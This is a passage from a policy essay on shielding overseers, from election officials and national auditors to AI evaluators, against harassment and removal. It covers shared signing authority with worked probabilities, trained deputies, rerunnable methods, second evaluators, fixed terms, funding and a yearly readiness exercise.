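Issue One's *Turning the Tide on Turnover* avoids this problem by counting departures directly, mainly from government websites, election results and news reports. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, examined 11 Western states between November 2020 and November 2025. Half of the counties lost at least one chief election official, and about 76% of the departures were voluntary. Nationally, about two in five of the local officials who ran the 2020 election had left before the 2024 cycle, according to Connecticut Public's *Voting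 officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (2025).

"Voluntary" departures include retirements and moves to better jobs as well as departures out of fear. Issue One's best evidence that hostility mattered is that turnover was higher in closely fought counties. Where the 2020 presidential result was within 5 percentage points, 80% of counties lost a chief official, compared with 40% where the margin exceeded 50 points. Closely fought counties probably faced more accusations of fraud, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as population, and turnover was higher in the most populous counties. Turnover had also been rising across the country since 2000.

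Public-health officials faced similar pressure during the pandemic. Amy Acton, Ohio's health director, resigned weeks after protesters carrying sexist and antisemitic signs came to her house, according to the Los Angeles Times.

AI had little to do with most of this. Many of the departures came before capable chatbots were widely available, and 65% of the threatened officials in the Brennan Center's latest survey had received threats in person. In the same survey, 63% worried that AI would make their jobs harder or more dangerous, but that figure measures expectations rather than experience.

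### Shared signatures

An attack can stop a report by sidelining the only person authorized to sign it. Jankowicz was the public face of the Governance Board, and after she resigned it went without a leader until the department closed it. Authorizing several people to sign reduces this risk, though by less than it would if each signer's chance of being sidelined were independent of the others'.

In an invented example, a campaign has a 5% chance of disabling every signatory at once, perhaps through a lawsuit against the whole organisation. Otherwise, each signatory has a 20% chance of being unavailable, independently of the others. If a report needs only one of *n* signatories to sign it, the chance that it is stopped is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ.

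| Signatories | Calculation | Chance of a stopped report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 | 5.2% |

Adding a second signatory helps a great deal, but adding a fourth makes little difference. With three signatories, the shared attack accounts for 5 of the 5.8 percentage points, and adding more signatories cannot remove those 5 points.

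The signing rule matters as much as the number of people. If all three had to sign, the report could go out only if there was no shared attack and all three were available. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 49%, so the report would be slightly more likely to be blocked than released. An evaluation group that adds co-signers to look more authoritative should therefore state that any one of them can release the report.

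A body can go further and publish under its own name alone, so that attackers have no obvious individual to search for. This would particularly help junior staff, who gain little from having their names on a contested report. The protection is only partial, because a subpoena can still reveal names, as the Stanford students discovered. Employers should not promise staff anonymity that a court or legislature can remove.

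The main objection to unnamed authorship is that it weakens accountability. Readers cannot check whether an unnamed evaluator owns shares in the company she assessed, and someone whose reputation is not at stake may work less carefully. Unnamed authorship was also one of the features that made Acutus look suspicious. An oversight body that hides all its authors would be asking readers to trust strangers, which it would tell its own staff not to do.

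This objection is right about full anonymity, but an organisation can be accountable without naming everyone. At least one senior person can sign and answer questions in public. The organisation can publish the financial interests of the whole team without linking them to names. It can also record who did which part of the work and leave that record with an outside trustee, who can give it to a proper inquiry. Readers lose some information, and junior researchers lose public credit, so anyone on the team who wants to be named should have the choice.

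### Trained deputies

A deputy with authority to sign also needs to understand the work. Issue One's account of Pinal County, Arizona, shows the danger. The county's elections director left for another job in early 2021 after more than five years, and each of the next three directors lasted less than seven months. Under one, a programming error led to misprinted ballots, and under another, the county certified results that contained errors. The third resigned, citing intimidation and attacks on her reputation and ethics.

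The trouble began with an ordinary resignation, so harassment did not cause all of it. Inexperience probably contributed to the errors, though Issue One does not establish this, and the errors then gave hostile residents real grounds for complaint. The county eventually put an experienced elected official in charge of its elections, who ran the 2024 election without major problems.

A deputy at an AI evaluator is ready to take over from the director when she has led at least one assessment from start to finish, can open every file and account it requires, and has written authority to sign. Letting her lead one assessment in four would achieve this, though it would slow some work. The support plan also needs to cover her from the start, because whoever drives out the director may target her next.

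### Methods that others can rerun

An evaluator should publish the test questions, the scoring code, the model version and the rule for deciding what counts as a failure, so that her finding does not rest on her reputation. She should also record any choices she made during the evaluation, since two competent teams can follow the same instructions and get different results.

The Stanford case suggests that openness helps more in a formal inquiry than in a public argument. The partnership published regularly and kept a record of every rumour it examined. In court, that record showed that its analyst had marked the activist's posts as outside the project's scope. But the same openness let critics take the figure of 22 million from the researchers' own analysis and misdescribe it.

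AI evaluators face a further difficulty because they cannot publish everything. Developers can train a model on published questions, which makes the next test meaningless, and some tests would help people build weapons. Evaluators can release a sample of questions and share the rest only with a trusted second team. They can also give a third party a hash of the full results on the day they finish, to prove later that nobody changed them after the dispute began.

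### A second independent evaluator

In the signatory example, almost all the remaining risk came from an attack on the whole organisation. An outside evaluator that could also release the main findings can reduce this risk. If the evaluator has a 20% chance of being unavailable, whatever happens to the first organisation, the chance that the report is stopped falls from 5.8% to 0.2 × 5.8%, or about 1.2%. A fourth signatory inside the first organisation would have reduced it only to 5.2%.

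Having a second evaluator works only if the two fail independently. The Election Integrity Partnership was a coalition of four organisations, but the lawsuit named people or institutions from all four. Partners who share a project, a funder and a set of emails can be attacked together. A better second evaluator has different funders, did not help design the first assessment, and has its own agreement with the developer for access to the model.

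That last condition is hard to meet. If a company can withdraw access from both evaluators on the same day, they share a weakness however separate they are otherwise. And few funders will pay for everything twice. It is more realistic for the second team to routinely repeat only the two or three results on which a decision depends. If the second team is brought in only after an accusation, this will look like an admission that the first team's work was doubtful.

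### Fixed terms and limits on dismissal

A fixed term prevents a minister or employer from ending a dispute by removing the person at its centre. The GDPR gives members of national data-protection authorities terms of at least four years. A government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

National audit offices often have stronger rules. The US comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can begin the removal process. Britain's comptroller and auditor general serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament. With a single long term, nobody can influence the holder by hinting at reappointment.

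Courts can enforce such rules, though slowly. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early when it replaced his office with a new authority. By then he had been out of the post for more than two years.

The American cases show two gaps in protection against dismissal. First, Stanford did not have to dismiss DiResta, because her contract ran out. An employer that wants to protect its overseers should therefore stagger their terms, so that only some end in any one year, and decide on renewals well before a contested report is due. Second, a law against dismissal does not help overseers who resign because they can no longer bear the job. In Arizona, eight of the 12 election officials with fixed terms who left for personal reasons did so before their terms ended.

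Limits on dismissal can also protect incompetent or dishonest overseers. The rules need an exception for proven misconduct and an independent person to judge it, because an employer that could decide alone what counts as misconduct would have no real limit on its power to dismiss overseers.

### Secure funding

How long an oversight body can survive a dispute, even one it would eventually win, depends on its money. The Observatory's only federal funding was a grant of $748,437 over five years, or about $150,000 a year, while its legal defence cost millions. Stanford could pay for that, but an evaluation group with twelve employees would probably have closed or settled on bad terms.

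Separate funding can keep part of the work going. The Observatory's academic journal, which had its own grant from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, survived when the main team shrank. An AI evaluator could keep money for its most important tests in a separate fund that its managers cannot use for other purposes.

The GDPR requires governments to give each data-protection authority adequate resources and a separate public budget, although many authorities still say they have too few staff and too little money. In Britain, a parliamentary commission approves the National Audit Office's budget, so the departments the office audits do not control its income.

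Private evaluators have no equivalent, and any funder they choose can be used to attack them. Critics used the Observatory's links with government as evidence of state censorship. They can call an evaluator captured if it takes money from AI companies, or ideological if it takes money from philanthropists who fear AI. Having several funders does not answer these charges, but it prevents one frightened donor from closing the organisation. A sensible but untested starting target would be for no funder to provide more than 30% of income and for reserves to cover six months of salaries. The reserves should be separate from any insurance for legal costs.

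### What private AI evaluators lack

A national auditor usually has a legal right to see the accounts, while a private AI evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show. The developer can also end the arrangement during a scandal without proving anything. The evaluator has no protected term, no guaranteed budget and no legislature expecting a report. The European AI Office has legal powers to demand information, but it is part of the European Commission and lacks the separate legal status of a data-protection authority.

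Contracts can provide some protections that the law does not. A developer could agree not to withdraw an evaluator's access because of an unproven accusation, to let a named deputy or second evaluator finish the work, and to let the evaluator announce publicly if an assessment ends early. Companies may refuse the last term because assessments can end early for innocent reasons. Including a neutral sentence that gives both sides' reasons would address most of that concern.

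Evaluators also have no one whose job is to defend their independence. National auditors have the INTOSAI Development Initiative, a body linked to their international association that supports audit offices around the world. When someone reports a threat to an audit office's independence, the initiative gathers information, assesses the case against agreed international principles, decides on a response such as a letter or public statement, and follows up.

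The mechanism relies on publicity and persuasion and cannot order a government to do anything. After Sierra Leone's president suspended the auditor general, Lara Taylor-Pearce, in November 2021, the initiative took up her case, but she never returned to the post. The mechanism does at least spare an auditor under attack from having to organise her own defence, and a government has to explain itself to people who know what independence requires.

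AI evaluators could set up something similar among themselves. They would have to be willing to publish findings against a member, because people would soon stop believing a group that always defended its own. Acting together can also help in court. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a coalition of researchers won a temporary block on a State Department policy after a judge found they were likely to show that it unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation. A small organisation might not have been able to afford the case on its own.

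### A yearly test of readiness

A rehearsal of the support plan checks whether people can get help. A body also needs to know whether its findings would still come out, which it can test once a year on a real assessment:

1. A manager chooses an assessment that is close to completion and announces an invented accusation against its lead evaluator, clearly marked as an exercise.
2. The lead evaluator stays out of the work for a week and answers no questions about it.
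3. The deputy completes the assessment and prepares it for signature, using only the files and access she already has.
4. A second evaluator repeats one important result from the written method.
5. Someone from outside the team compares the draft from before the exercise with the version the deputy would have released.

The exercise will probably turn up mundane problems, such as a password that only one person knows or a contract that names the absent evaluator as the sole contact. These are easy to fix when there is no attack. The exercise cannot reproduce fear, so a team that passes may still do badly under real threats.

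The body should therefore track the same measures after any actual attack. Researchers already collect some of them in election offices. The Elections and Voting Information Center's *Understanding the EVIC Local Election Official Survey and Looking Ahead to 2026* describes survey questions about threats, resulting staff departures, and each office's readiness for turnover.

| Measure | How to count it | What could mislead |
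|---|---|---|
| Days of delay | Working days between the planned and actual release of each report | Managers may set later dates to avoid missing them |
| Staff who leave | Departures within a year of an attack, compared with earlier years and with teams that nobody attacked | Small numbers, and people who hide their reasons |
| Findings softened | Conclusions weakened or removed after the attack began, with the recorded reason for each | Some changes correct real errors |
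| Time to restore normal work | Days until the body is again producing reports at its usual rate | A body can return to its usual rate by choosing safer subjects |

The third measure is the most important. It is also the hardest to collect, because evaluators who soften a finding out of fear may not admit it even to themselves. The outside reader needs the dated drafts and should ask for the evidence behind each change. For example, an early draft might have twelve findings, three of which are weaker in the final version. New test results might explain two of the changes, while the file contains only a note that the wording of the third "seemed safer". The body's directors should ask about that change before the report is released, while the evaluator can still restore the original wording.
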